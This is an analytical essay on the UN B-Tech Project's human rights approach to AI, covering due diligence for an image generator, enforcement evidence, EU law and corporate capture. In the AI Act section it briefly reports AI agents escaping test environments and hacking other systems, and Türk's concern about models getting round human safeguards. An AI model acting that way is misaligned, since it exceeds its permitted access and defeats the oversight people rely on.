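# Criticisms and defences of the UN B-Tech Project's human rights approach to AI risk

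## The UN Guiding Principles and what the B-Tech Project asks of AI companies

The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) launched the B-Tech Project in 2019 to help technology companies and governments apply the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Since 2023 the project has focused particularly on generative AI. Its staff publish guidance, bring companies and civil society groups together, and advise policymakers, but they cannot inspect a company, fine it or order it to change a product.

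Critics and defenders of this approach disagree about whether guidance without enforcement changes what companies do, whether companies' ready acceptance of it counts in its favour, and whether a human rights framework suits frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. B-Tech interprets the standard set by the Guiding Principles for the technology industry, but many of the critics write about the Principles themselves, or about company self-regulation in general, and never mention B-Tech.

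### The three pillars and their legal force

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) have three pillars. The first is the state's duty to protect, under which governments must use laws, policies and courts to protect people from human rights abuses by others, including companies. The second is the company's responsibility to respect, under which businesses should avoid infringing people's rights and address any harm they are involved in. The third is access to remedy after harm has occurred, which can include compensation, an apology, a fine or a court order to stop the harmful practice. Courts and other state bodies are mainly responsible for providing remedies, but companies should also run their own complaint channels.

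The Guiding Principles set out binding duties for states but not for companies. States "must" protect people and "must" take steps to give victims a remedy (Principles 1 and 25), while companies "should" respect rights (Principle 11). The states' duties come from treaties that governments had already joined, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under the introductory text, the Guiding Principles should not be read as "creating new international law obligations". The states' duties are duties of conduct, so a state does not breach them every time a company on its territory abuses someone. It breaches them when the abuse is attributable to the state, or when the state fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress it.

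Companies are not parties to those treaties. John Ruggie, the Harvard political scientist who drafted the Guiding Principles for the UN, based companies' responsibility to respect human rights on social expectation, and the official commentary describes it as a "global standard of expected conduct" for every business, whatever its size. National law mostly determines legal liability, which is a separate question. Ignoring the Guiding Principles is therefore not illegal in itself, though the same conduct may well break a privacy or criminal statute. A government may also write parts of the Guiding Principles into law as part of a "smart mix" of mandatory and voluntary measures.

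The Guiding Principles are not legally binding, but they ask companies to respect rights set out in treaties that their home states may not have ratified. The United States has signed but not ratified the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, and China has signed but not ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under Principle 12, American and Chinese AI companies are still responsible for respecting the rights in both covenants, as well as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Labour Organization's core labour principles.

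### Human rights due diligence, worked through on one product

In human rights due diligence, a company looks for risks to rights-holders, the people whose rights its conduct may affect, rather than risks to itself, as in ordinary business due diligence. Principle 17 divides the process into four steps: assess the harm, act on the findings, track the results and communicate them. The process is ongoing because products and their uses change.

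In a hypothetical but realistic case, a company releases an image generator, and some users upload photographs of classmates, colleagues or celebrities and use it to make sexual images of them. The people pictured have not consented to any of this.

Assessment should start well before that happens. Under Principle 18, a company should assess its effects on rights before a new activity, before major decisions such as a product launch, and periodically afterwards. It should also consult the people who may be affected or, if it cannot reach them, credible independent experts such as human rights defenders. Consultation is difficult for the company behind the image generator because the people most at risk are not its customers and cannot know in advance that they will be targets. The company would probably have to talk to organisations that support victims of image abuse and to the groups most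 affected by it, including women and teenage girls.

The company then has to work out whether it is causing a harm, contributing to it or directly linked to it, because the Guiding Principles set different expectations for each. Much also depends on the company's leverage, or its ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm.

| Involvement | In the image generator case | What the company should do | Remedy |
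|---|---|---|---|
| Causing: the company's own activity does the harm | The company publishes a sexual image of a real person in its promotional gallery | Stop or prevent the harm | Provide it or cooperate in providing it |
| Contributing: the company's acts or omissions help someone else do the harm | The company ships the product without filters, reads the complaints and changes nothing | Stop its contribution and use its leverage to reduce the harm that remains | Provide it or cooperate in providing it |
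| Direct link: the company has not contributed, but a business relationship ties the harm to its product | The company licenses a well-guarded model to an app maker, who strips out the safeguards | Use its leverage, try to gain more, and consider ending the relationship | None expected, though the company may help |

BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation*, a guide for generative AI from a consultancy and business network, relies on the same two factors, the company's connection to the harm and its leverage. The categories are less clear-cut in practice. The commentary to Principle 13 counts omissions as activities, so a company that could fairly call the first few images a misuse of its product has a much weaker claim if it still hasn't acted by the hundredth complaint. The classification also has financial consequences, because a company should help to remedy a harm it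 contributed to but need not remedy one to which it is only directly linked. The company itself makes the initial classification.

Assessment also covers severity, which has three parts: how grave the harm is (scale), how many people it reaches (scope), and whether anyone can put it right. Sexual images of real people rate badly on all three, because the humiliation is serious, a popular generator can produce thousands of such images, and nobody can reliably recall a picture that has spread online. Practitioners usually add likelihood. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) includes it when turning the Guiding Principles' criteria into tests of AI models. The paper's method is to identify the tasks in which a model could plausibly harm someone's rights, design measures for each dimension of risk, and then analyse the effects in particular settings of use. For the image generator, that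 might mean requesting nude pictures of real people, counting how often the model complies, and judging who gets hurt if the setting is a school. The paper covers only what models put out and leaves the supply chain aside, so a test of this kind would detect the sexual images but not any harm to the workers who sort abusive pictures so that the company can train its filter.

Under Principle 24, a company should address all its harms, but if it cannot do so all at once, it should start with the most severe and those that delay would make impossible to repair. If the image generator also draws nearly every doctor as a man and imitates living illustrators, both may be real harms to rights. The sexual images still come first, starting with those of children, because each day of delay makes more of them impossible to withdraw. The order does not depend on popularity with customers or cost to the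 company. Severity is relative to the other harms the company has identified, so the ranking leaves out any harm that nobody looked for.

Acting on the findings (Principle 19) partly means making someone senior enough responsible for the problem, with a budget and the authority to delay a release. Measures might include removing sexual material from the training data, refusing to undress people in uploaded photographs, scanning finished images and closing the accounts of repeat offenders. For business customers, the company can write conditions into the licence and cut off those who break them. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it loses most of that leverage on the day of release, which is a strong reason to address the problem beforehand. The measures should also respect other rights, because a filter crude enough to block every nude will also block medical illustrations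 and a good deal of art.

Tracking (Principle 20) should draw on numbers as well as the views of those affected. The company could measure how often its filters fail and how long it takes to act on a complaint, and break the results down by gender. It would need to interpret the figures carefully, since complaints can fall because there are fewer images or because victims have given up on the complaint form.

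The communication requirements in Principle 21 are stricter for a company in this position than for most, because a business whose operations pose severe risks should report formally, with enough detail for outsiders to judge whether its response is adequate. The report should include the failure rates but omit the exact wording that defeats the filter and anything that identifies a victim. Principle 21 also protects "legitimate requirements of commercial confidentiality", which a company could cite to avoid publishing its failure rates.

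If the company has contributed to the harm, as seems likely here, then under Principle 22 it should provide a remedy or cooperate in one. This could mean deleting the images from its own servers, helping to get copies taken down elsewhere, paying compensation and handing evidence to the police. Principle 29 adds a complaint channel open to anyone the product may harm, and Principle 31 lists criteria for it, including that people know about it, can use it and can trust it to be fair. A form that only account holders can reach would fail, because the woman in the picture may never have heard of the product. The company's channel must also not prevent her from going to court.

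### From general principles to technology companies

The Guiding Principles contain nothing specific to software. Privacy International, a campaign group, has observed that technology companies escaped the scrutiny other industries received, largely because their products are complex and their effects on society are new. The UN Human Rights Office's *UN Human Rights Business & Human Rights in Technology scoping paper* (2019) sets out the plan for B-Tech and starts from the premise that all three pillars of the Principles could help determine which duties fall to states and which to companies.

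The guidance began with *An introduction to the UN Guiding Principles in the age of technology* (2020) and soon turned to what B-Tech calls end-use, the harm that comes from what people do with a product after it leaves the company, as with the image generator. Two papers from December 2020 cover different steps of due diligence. *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) covers assessing the risks, and *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) covers responding to them. *Addressing Business Model Related Human Rights Risks* (2021) then turned to risks from how a company makes its money, which can arise even when no customer misuses the product.

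B-Tech also works with companies directly. In May 2021 it started a Community of Practice, which *B-Tech launches Community of Practice with tech company representatives* (2021) describes as a small cohort that would meet over a year with B-Tech staff and outside experts. *B-Tech presents the Tech Company Community of Practice (CoP)* (2021) lists twelve companies that took part in 2021: Apple, Cisco, Cloudflare, Ericsson, Facebook, Google, HPE, Microsoft, Salesforce, Twitter, Verizon and Vodafone. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them. The group's work informs B-Tech's guidance, and its public output includes case studies that do not name the companies involved. B-Tech's other work, listed in the UN staff magazine UN Today, includes public webinars, a tool for investors, a programme for Africa and a working group that brings in civil society.

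### The generative AI papers and the taxonomy

In November 2023, after six months of research and consultation, the project released three papers on generative AI: a main paper on responsible development and deployment, an overview of company practice, and the "Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI". The announcement, *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023), particularly emphasises the role of companies that build advanced foundation models, the large models on which other firms base their products. Thorough due diligence by these companies gives everyone further down the chain information they can use. For example, an app maker that licenses the image generator could start from the developer's findings about which requests get past the filter.

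The taxonomy sorts the risks under ten rights:

- freedom from physical and psychological harm
- equality before the law and protection against discrimination
- privacy
- property
- freedom of thought, religion, conscience and opinion
- freedom of expression and access to information
- taking part in public affairs
- work and earning a living
- the rights of the child
- culture, art and science

It deals with harms that have already appeared or are imminent. The sexual images fall under at least three of the headings: psychological harm, privacy and discrimination (since most targets are women). When they show a child, they also fall under a fourth.

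AI companies more often describe their aims as "safe" or "ethical" AI than in terms of human rights. B-Tech argues in the project's announcement that human rights terms direct attention to specific harms to people's dignity and equality, come with agreed norms for judging those harms, and give governments, companies and campaigners a shared language. The argument about agreed norms seems the strongest, because a company can define "safe" to suit its product but cannot amend the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Human rights terms still leave practical questions open, since knowing that an image violates privacy does not tell an engineer what failure rate in a filter is tolerable. *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, an interview published by the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), makes the related point that the human rights implications depend on the tool, the sector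 and the rule of law in the country.

Some pages and copies of the taxonomy are dated November 2023 and others May 2024. The announcement, dated 27 November 2023, lists the taxonomy among the published papers, so the November date is the original one. The later date probably belongs to a reissued copy, which would also explain why Lazzaro (2024), in *A UN Report on AI and human rights highlights dangers*, still called it recent in June 2024.

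### The reports to the Human Rights Council

B-Tech's papers are guidance from a project, but the UN Human Rights Office has also taken the subject to the Human Rights Council, the body of member states that endorsed the Guiding Principles. A report by OHCHR (2022) on technology companies in general drew on B-Tech's work, and in 2025 the Office presented another, with a particular focus on AI, at the Council's 59th session.

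The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary of the 2025 report lists recommendations for states, companies and investors. States should require companies to conduct human rights due diligence throughout an AI system's life, and should ensure that victims can obtain a remedy. Companies should conduct that due diligence, set up working complaint channels, consult the people affected and be open about their record. Investors should favour businesses that respect rights when they build or use AI. The report also covers the often exploitative conditions of workers who prepare data for AI systems, which tests of a model's outputs cannot detect. Most of its recommendations to companies were already in the 2011 Guiding Principles. The recommendation to states goes further, because Principle 3 let them choose their own mix of measures, while the Office now wants due diligence to be compulsory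 for AI.

At the same session, the Council received a separate report from the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025), a body of independent experts, on businesses and governments that buy and use AI without developing it. The Office published another report on AI in June 2026, mainly about states' obligations. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the report recommends that states refrain from deploying certain AI systems, or ban particular uses, where nobody can effectively reduce the risks.

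## Whether guidance without enforcement can change what AI companies do

The case against relying on guidance has three steps:

1. No one can compel a company to follow the Guiding Principles or B-Tech's advice.
2. AI companies compete with each other and will not accept costly restraint unless someone compels them.
3. The approach therefore cannot prevent serious harm.

The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a think tank, made a similar case to a UN consultation in May 2026. In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), IHRB wrote that the companies behind the most consequential AI systems have responsibilities that "voluntary self-regulation alone cannot discharge". It called for binding rules on risk disclosure before release, independent audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and asked what leverage anyone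 has when a major AI company declines to take part. IHRB was criticising self-regulation in general, so applying its argument to B-Tech is an inference, but it seems a fair one because B-Tech's advice works only if companies choose to take it.

### Whether anyone can compel a company

Companies can legally ignore B-Tech's papers, but courts enforce other laws that the same conduct may break. *Retreat or respect?*, a 2026 analysis of American companies by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, gives several examples. In March 2026, juries in California and New Mexico found Meta liable in cases about young people's mental health, platform safety and consumer protection. French courts found the cosmetics group Yves Rocher liable for harm linked to its operations in Turkey, under a law that requires large companies to carry out due diligence. UN News (2025) reported that Volker Türk,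 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had also pointed to rulings against companies in Brazil, the United Kingdom, the United States, Thailand and Colombia.

Governments can also compel companies through procurement. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) gives the example of Chile, where standard tender documents ask AI suppliers for bias analyses and extra data protection measures. Procurement gives a government leverage only over companies that want its contracts.

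Lawsuits usually come after the harm, and a purchasing rule protects only the people affected by the purchase. Where no law requires a company to look for harm in advance, the first step of the argument holds, and much then depends on what companies choose to do.

### What technology companies have done without compulsion

The longest record is the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Accusations and actions*, which covers January 2013 to December 2023. The centre collects allegations of abuse that campaign groups and the media have published, then invites the company concerned to respond. It sent more than 700 invitations to over 300 technology companies and received answers to 48%, a lower rate than from clothing, natural resources or food companies. Technology companies' response rate fell from 57% in 2018 to 40% in 2023.

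The figures measure whether companies reply, not how they behave. A company can reply with a flat denial, or fix the problem without replying. The decline still looks bad, because replying is about the least a company can do. The sample also leans towards famous companies, because it depends on what others have published. Ten companies received a quarter of the invitations, led by Meta with 43. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the ten, and the record ends just as generative AI was becoming widespread.

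Companies that had made voluntary commitments replied more often. Those with a human rights policy answered 62% of requests, compared with 36% for companies with no such policy, code of conduct or transparency report. Members of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary UN scheme for responsible business, answered 65%. This is mild evidence in favour of approaches like B-Tech's, although companies that join such schemes may already have been willing to talk. Apple, however, took part in B-Tech's Community of Practice in 2021 but answered none of the 13 requests it received over the whole period.

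For due diligence itself, the best recent evidence is a benchmark from January 2026. Researchers at the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies on their social and environmental record, assessed what 200 influential technology companies disclose about AI. The results appear in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*:

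| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Public AI principles | 77 |
| Respect for human rights within those principles | 41 |
| How it governs AI internally | 24 |
| Proof of comprehensive human rights impact assessments of its AI | 0 |

Microsoft came closest on the last row, with an assessment it commissioned of technologies it licenses to law enforcement agencies. The zero counts only published proof, so some companies may run thorough assessments and keep them private. Keeping them private would still fall short of the Guiding Principles where the risks are severe, because Principle 21 then asks for formal public reporting.

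The benchmark also contains evidence that some companies act without being compelled. The number with public AI principles rose from 52 in 2023 to 77, and investors seem to have caused part of the rise. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), a coalition of investors approached 44 technology companies from September 2022, and 19 of them published their first AI principles within a year and a half. Some acknowledged that the coalition had prompted or hastened the decision. The coalition has no legal power, though its members now manage $11.3 trillion.

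In 2024 the investors began asking for evidence of implementation, including human rights impact assessments. Progress has been much slower since then, and the largest American cloud companies have mostly avoided discussing the issue. Companies without a legal duty have thus been fairly willing to publish principles, which costs little, but much less willing to show that they examine their products for harm, which costs money and can produce embarrassing results. The critics' argument requires only that companies will not accept restraints that hurt their business unless the law compels them, and the evidence favours the critics on this narrower claim.

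Some findings suggest that legal pressure works better. Sustainable Brands' *90% of World's 2K Most Influential Companies Falling Short on Human Rights* reported that companies based in countries with human rights legislation scored nearly 60% higher on due diligence in an earlier edition of the Alliance's benchmark of 2,000 companies. This is a correlation, and such countries may also have stronger unions or more demanding investors. Legislation had not solved the problem either, since only 6% of all the companies fully met the due diligence indicators.

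The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025) scores 14 of the largest technology companies on more than 300 aspects of their published policies, and none scored above 50%. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent improved most, which the researchers attributed to a Chinese regulatory crackdown and pressure from foreign investors. All three still disclosed nothing about government demands to hand over user data or restrict content, which suggests that a state can make companies more open without requiring openness about its own conduct.

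Companies' voluntary efforts may also depend on whether they expect legislation. In April 2026 the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre surveyed 54 leading American companies about their human rights programmes. Only 13 replied, of which five had cut human rights staff and eight had kept or increased them. Six of the 13 named the changing political or regulatory environment outside the United States as a factor, as did 40 of the 85 people in a parallel survey of those who had left human rights jobs at companies, consultancies and similar organisations. Respondents especially cited the weakening of the EU's due diligence directive. The samples are small and self-selected, but the answers suggest that some companies may have hired staff to prepare for a legal duty and lost interest when that duty was reduced.

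None of these studies directly tests whether competition stops AI companies from holding back, but statements from the companies suggest that their leaders think it does. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for giving safeguards time to catch up and for more coordination between companies. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). If each company could easily slow down alone, it would need the others' agreement less. Companies could coordinate without being compelled by the state, but each would have to trust the others to keep to the agreement, and outsiders would have to trust them all.

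### The smart mix and the duties of states

Defenders of the Guiding Principles can accept most of this evidence and still reject the conclusion, because Ruggie designed the company's responsibility to work alongside the state's duty to protect. The commentary to Principle 3 asks states to consider a smart mix of measures, both national and international. For the image generator, the mix might include a criminal law against making sexual images of people without their consent, a regulator that can test the product, and a statute that requires the developer to look for such harms before release. Voluntary guidance would then cover matters that change too quickly for a statute, such as how to test a filter against the latest ways of getting around it.

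On this view, the critics treat B-Tech's advice to companies as if it were the whole approach. Their conclusion largely follows from the first two steps if "the approach" means only that advice, but not if it means the Guiding Principles as a whole, which already provide for states to compel companies.

UN bodies have increasingly emphasised mandatory measures. In its 2025 report, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights asked states to require robust human rights due diligence throughout the life cycle of AI systems, and to prohibit the deployment of systems that cannot comply with human rights standards. It also asked for independent oversight, and for companies and public authorities to bear the burden of proof when someone alleges harm from AI. Changing the burden of proof would matter a great deal to victims, because they can rarely see how a system reached its decision.

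The report drew on more than 75 written submissions and described a shift from voluntary guidelines towards binding rules. It offers limited support for regulating frontier developers, because it leaves developers aside and deals mainly with systems built for specific tasks. The Working Group noted only in general terms that the same duties apply at every stage, including development.

The UN Human Rights Office's June 2026 report on states' obligations covers the whole AI life cycle and makes human rights due diligence the central concept, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The Office has a firmer legal footing with states than with companies, because states are bound by the treaties they have joined. But the report is not binding, and the Office cannot compel a government to legislate or a company to delay a release.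 The defence therefore depends on what governments have enacted.

### How much of the mix has become law

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive is the most ambitious attempt to turn the Guiding Principles' process into law for large companies in general. Lawmakers have since removed its EU-wide rules on civil liability, which would have helped victims to sue, and its duty to adopt climate transition plans, as the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reported. They also narrowed it to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover inside the EU. Companies need not comply until July 2029.

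Even in its original form, the directive suited AI poorly. It covers a company's own operations and its suppliers, but downstream it extends only to activities such as distribution, transport and storage. It could help the workers who label training data for a large AI company but would do little about customers misusing an image generator, the kind of end-use harm that B-Tech's guidance addresses.

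The EU's AI Act comes closer to what the critics want. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious effects on fundamental rights. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

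The Act may soon face its first serious test. In December 2026, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption excludes such testing. If they are right, the strongest AI law in force would not cover some of the most worrying conduct so far.

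An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). These systems are used in areas such as hiring and law enforcement, where discrimination is a central concern.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is the first binding treaty on the subject, but it lets each state decide how far, if at all, its measures apply to private companies that are not acting for public authorities. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights criticised that gap, along with the exemptions for national security and defence.

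A general treaty on business and human rights would go further by obliging states to regulate companies. In 2014 the Human Rights Council set up a working group to negotiate one, against the votes of the United States and the EU states on the Council. The talks were continuing in late 2025, when Türk reaffirmed his support for them, as United Nations in Bahrain reported. Even a finished treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Mandatory rules are weakest where they would matter most for frontier AI, because the United States and China, which host the leading frontier companies, have no general law requiring human rights due diligence.

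### Sexual images under guidance and under law

Sexual images made without consent allow a more direct comparison, because both B-Tech and the EU have dealt with them. B-Tech's taxonomy of November 2023 covers this harm, and by then any company could have found advice on how to assess and reduce it. Sustainable Investor's *Global Benchmark Highlights AI's Human Rights Blind Spot* reported that in January 2026 the British government nevertheless announced new laws and a regulatory investigation, after people used X's chatbot, Grok, to make intimate images of others without their consent.

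Twitter, now X, belonged to B-Tech's Community of Practice in 2021, when it was the top company in the Ranking Digital Rights index. After Elon Musk bought it, it fell to seventh place, the largest drop in the index's history. The World Benchmarking Alliance published that result months before the Grok scandal. The case shows that a company's past participation guarantees little once its owners and priorities change, but one case cannot show that B-Tech's advice was bad or that nobody at Twitter used it.

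The EU responded by banning "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material under the AI Act from 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). A provider that breaks one of the Act's prohibitions risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban still applies when a company changes owners. It also covers businesses that guidance could never have persuaded, because due diligence cannot make an app sold for undressing people harmless.

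The law has weaknesses too. It took effect three years after the taxonomy and almost a year after the Grok scandal, and it is too new for anyone to measure its results. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights pointed out in 2025 that the Act let companies export banned systems outside the EU. If that also holds for the new ban, a European company could still sell a nudification app to users elsewhere. The Working Group also noted that the Act does not let public interest groups file complaints on behalf of victims.

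A fine does not help the woman in the picture get copies taken down, whereas under the Guiding Principles the company should provide a remedy or cooperate in one. The Principles also apply in countries with no ban, but companies can decline to follow them, which they cannot do with a ban.

### What Türk's open letter concedes

On 14 September 2026, a week after urging action on AI in a speech (UN News, *AI*, 2026), Türk sent an open letter to governments and AI developers. In it, he called voluntary self-regulation by frontier AI companies "nowhere near sufficient" to address existing harms or to stop advanced autonomous models from getting round human safeguards, according to Global Issues. He also complained that the world relies almost entirely on a few powerful companies to make the right choices (The New Indian Express, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026).

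Türk asked the states that host these companies to make human rights due diligence mandatory, to require reports of serious incidents and to verify what AI systems can do. *В ООН призвали к срочным мерам из-за беспрецедентных рисков со стороны ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, adds that the verifiers should be independent and technically competent, with access to models, documentation and test environments. Türk also asked companies to build a sector-wide due diligence system with agreed safety standards and independent monitoring. He welcomed Amodei's proposal and other industry initiatives, but insisted that governments must act as well.

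Türk's position concedes a good deal to the critics. He heads the office that runs B-Tech, and he accepts that the choices of frontier companies are not enough to protect people. He was discussing self-regulation and did not name B-Tech, but a company that follows B-Tech's advice voluntarily is still regulating itself, so his criticism applies by implication. His call for verification goes further, because the Guiding Principles leave a company to assess itself and he now wants outsiders with access to the models to check.

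He still supports human rights due diligence, but wants states to compel companies to carry it out, which is consistent with the first pillar and with what his Office told the Human Rights Council in 2025. Not all the critics think that law will be enough. *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026), by the World Benchmarking Alliance, which has documented the companies' failings, argues that the outcome will depend equally on companies' own conduct and on whether investors can hold them to account.

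B-Tech keeps a useful role in this arrangement, but a smaller one than its papers for companies might suggest. A law that requires due diligence has to define what counts as adequate for a model with millions of uses, and B-Tech has worked on that question for longer than most regulators. Its advice could also discourage companies from doing only the legal minimum. Several respondents to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's survey said their former employers were moving from an "ambitious" approach to human rights to a "compliance-based" one. In the United States and China, no general due diligence law backs B-Tech's guidance, and the record of technology companies gives little reason to expect that guidance alone will produce costly restraint there.

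## Whether wide acceptance is a strength or a sign of corporate capture

Supporters of B-Tech often point to how many governments and companies accept the Guiding Principles, on which the project is based. The 2024 UN policy brief *Human rights based principles for AI governance and business* describes the project as building on the "well-accepted" Guiding Principles, and UN Today calls its advice a "broadly accepted roadmap". Some critics of the Guiding Principles find this acceptance suspicious, because companies that are content with a text meant to restrain them may have shaped it to suit themselves.

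Corporate capture occurs when companies gain enough influence over a public body or process to turn it to their own interests. From outside, it can look much like consultation, lobbying, or dependence on companies for facts that only they have.

| Relationship | What happens | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | A public body asks companies and others for their views, then decides for itself | Open invitations, published submissions, and a final text that sometimes goes against the companies |
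| Lobbying | Companies press for the outcome they want, and may fail | Letters, meetings and campaigns aimed at a particular decision |
| Dependence on information | The body relies on facts that only companies hold | Findings that rest on company data no outsider can check |
| Capture | The body serves the companies at the expense of its mandate | Proposals that the body drops after companies object, without a good independent reason, or funding that depends on the result |

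In 2022, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights asked about "undue" corporate influence, the subject of IHRB's *Submission on Corporate Political Engagement to the UN Working Group* (2022). The word "undue" implies that some influence is proper. Campaign groups tend to accept less of it. In a statement on the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ending corporate capture of the United Nations* page, they complained that partnerships between UN agencies and companies such as Shell and Coca-Cola weaken the UN's willingness to act. That may be so, but a partnership shows only contact, and to show capture a critic would also have to identify something the UN body stopped doing because of it.

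### The case from acceptance

The Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles unanimously on 16 June 2011, after two earlier UN projects had failed. Governments abandoned a code of conduct for transnational corporations in 1992, after 15 years of negotiation. In 2004 the Council's predecessor declined to adopt draft Norms that would have given companies direct human rights obligations. Ruggie often pointed out that the Council had never before endorsed a normative text that governments had not negotiated themselves. Martens reported this in *Corporate Influence on the Business and Human Rights Agenda* (2014), a critical study published by the campaign group Global Policy Forum and two German church aid agencies.

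Other organisations also adopted the ideas in the UN Guiding Principles. *The Impact of the UN Guiding Principles on Business Attitudes* (Muchlinski, 2021) reports that the OECD added a human rights section to its guidelines for multinational companies in 2011, and that the International Labour Organization added human rights due diligence to its own declaration in 2017. In 2016 the Council of Europe recommended that its member states implement the Guiding Principles. The OECD's adoption had a practical effect because governments that follow its guidelines must run contact points that hear complaints about companies. The Guiding Principles do not provide a way to hear such complaints at international level.

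This acceptance also supports B-Tech's argument about a shared language. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights, whose members managed $3.5 trillion, responded to B-Tech's scoping paper with *UN OHCHR B-Tech Project Consultation* (2019), which applied the responsibility to respect human rights to investors themselves. Even some people who wanted binding law drew its content from the Guiding Principles. The economist Joseph Stiglitz told a UN forum in 2013 that such norms were critical but insufficient, and called for a treaty to enshrine them. At a B-Tech event in July 2026, the OECD's representatives said that companies already had the due diligence framework they needed and that the problem was implementation and enforcement, according to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026).

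Ruggie had a practical reason for seeking a text that governments and business could both accept. He argued that a treaty might take a quarter of a century or never arrive, while states and companies could adopt the measures in the Guiding Principles fairly quickly. He called his approach "principled pragmatism", which Muchlinski summarises as a commitment both to stronger protection of human rights and to whatever works best for the people affected. Ruggie also had a legal objection to the Norms, which asserted that many provisions of treaties written for states also bound companies. He found little basis for that in international law.

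Ruggie expected further work to follow the Guiding Principles, and called their endorsement "the end of the beginning". In 2014 he suggested that a treaty might be a suitable way to address the worst abuses, though he had serious doubts about one covering all of business and human rights.

Wide acceptance is a good argument for the Guiding Principles as a starting point. A campaigner who cites them to Microsoft does not first have to argue that they apply. Acceptance is much weaker evidence that the standard is demanding enough, since people can agree on a text because it requires little of them.

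### Whether business accepted the text because it did not bind

*Treating human rights lightly*, a chapter by the legal scholar Surya Deva in a 2013 book he edited with David Bilchitz, criticised both the "consensus rhetoric" around the Guiding Principles and their language. Muchlinski cites him among critics who find the Principles inadequate because they put no binding human rights duty on companies. The Principles also use mild wording, usually describing harm by a company as an "adverse impact" rather than a violation.

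The consensus was also narrower than the unanimous endorsement suggests, because only states sit on the Council. Martens records that 28 civil society organisations and social movements asked the Council not to endorse the text, and that Human Rights Watch accused it of endorsing the status quo. Two years later Ecuador, speaking for 85 states, called the Guiding Principles "only a partial answer" and asked for a binding instrument.

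Martens also compares what business groups wanted with what they got. The International Chamber of Commerce and the International Organisation of Employers campaigned against the Norms and sent governments a 40-page document opposing them. After Ruggie's appointment in 2005, the two associations wrote to him that they hoped his work would, among other things, explicitly recognise that no new international framework was needed. In 2011 they welcomed the finished text, partly because it did not seek to create international obligations or assign legal liability. Before the Council met, Ruggie had encouraged companies to send letters of support, and Coca-Cola and General Electric did so. By his own account, the letters helped to firm up support among delegations.

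Most of this is lobbying, some of it at Ruggie's invitation. The best evidence of capture is what happened to a proposal for a global ombudsman to hear complaints from victims. Ruggie raised it in 2008 as one possible solution, the business associations objected, and he did not pursue it. Martens concludes that he dropped it because of their objections. That may well be right, but Ruggie had stressed the difficulties of such an office when he first suggested it, and some governments also opposed stronger measures. The United States had said in 2005 that it would oppose any future resolution unless it ruled out advancing the Norms or a code of conduct.

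The match between the 2005 letter and the final text is weaker evidence. Ruggie had already helped design the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme, so he probably agreed with much of the letter before he read it. Martens suspects that the choice of Ruggie had "set a clear political course". If so, the decisive influence came before the consultations began, and their records would not show it.

Muchlinski's history supports part of each reading. In the 1970s and 1980s, companies resisted almost any international standard for their conduct. As late as 1993, the chair of a tobacco company replied to an Amnesty International report on torture in China by saying it was inappropriate for the firm to comment on human rights violations. Public anger over Shell's operations in Nigeria, among other cases, then pushed companies towards voluntary codes. Muchlinski calls the Guiding Principles "institutionalized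 voluntarism" because they set much higher expectations for companies' internal procedures but do not impose international legal liability. He thinks it "clearly arguable" that business interests kept the text focused on procedure, but also that Ruggie would in all probability have failed if he had insisted on binding norms.

The business associations' own statements leave little doubt that they were won over partly by the lack of legal force. But they also made a concession, because in 2004 they had maintained that only states have human rights obligations, and in 2011 they welcomed a text under which every company should respect human rights even where the local government does not. This was a compromise in which business kept the point it cared about most. Calling it capture also assumes that a stronger text could have been agreed. The failures of 1992 and 2004 make that doubtful, although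 business opposition helped to cause both.

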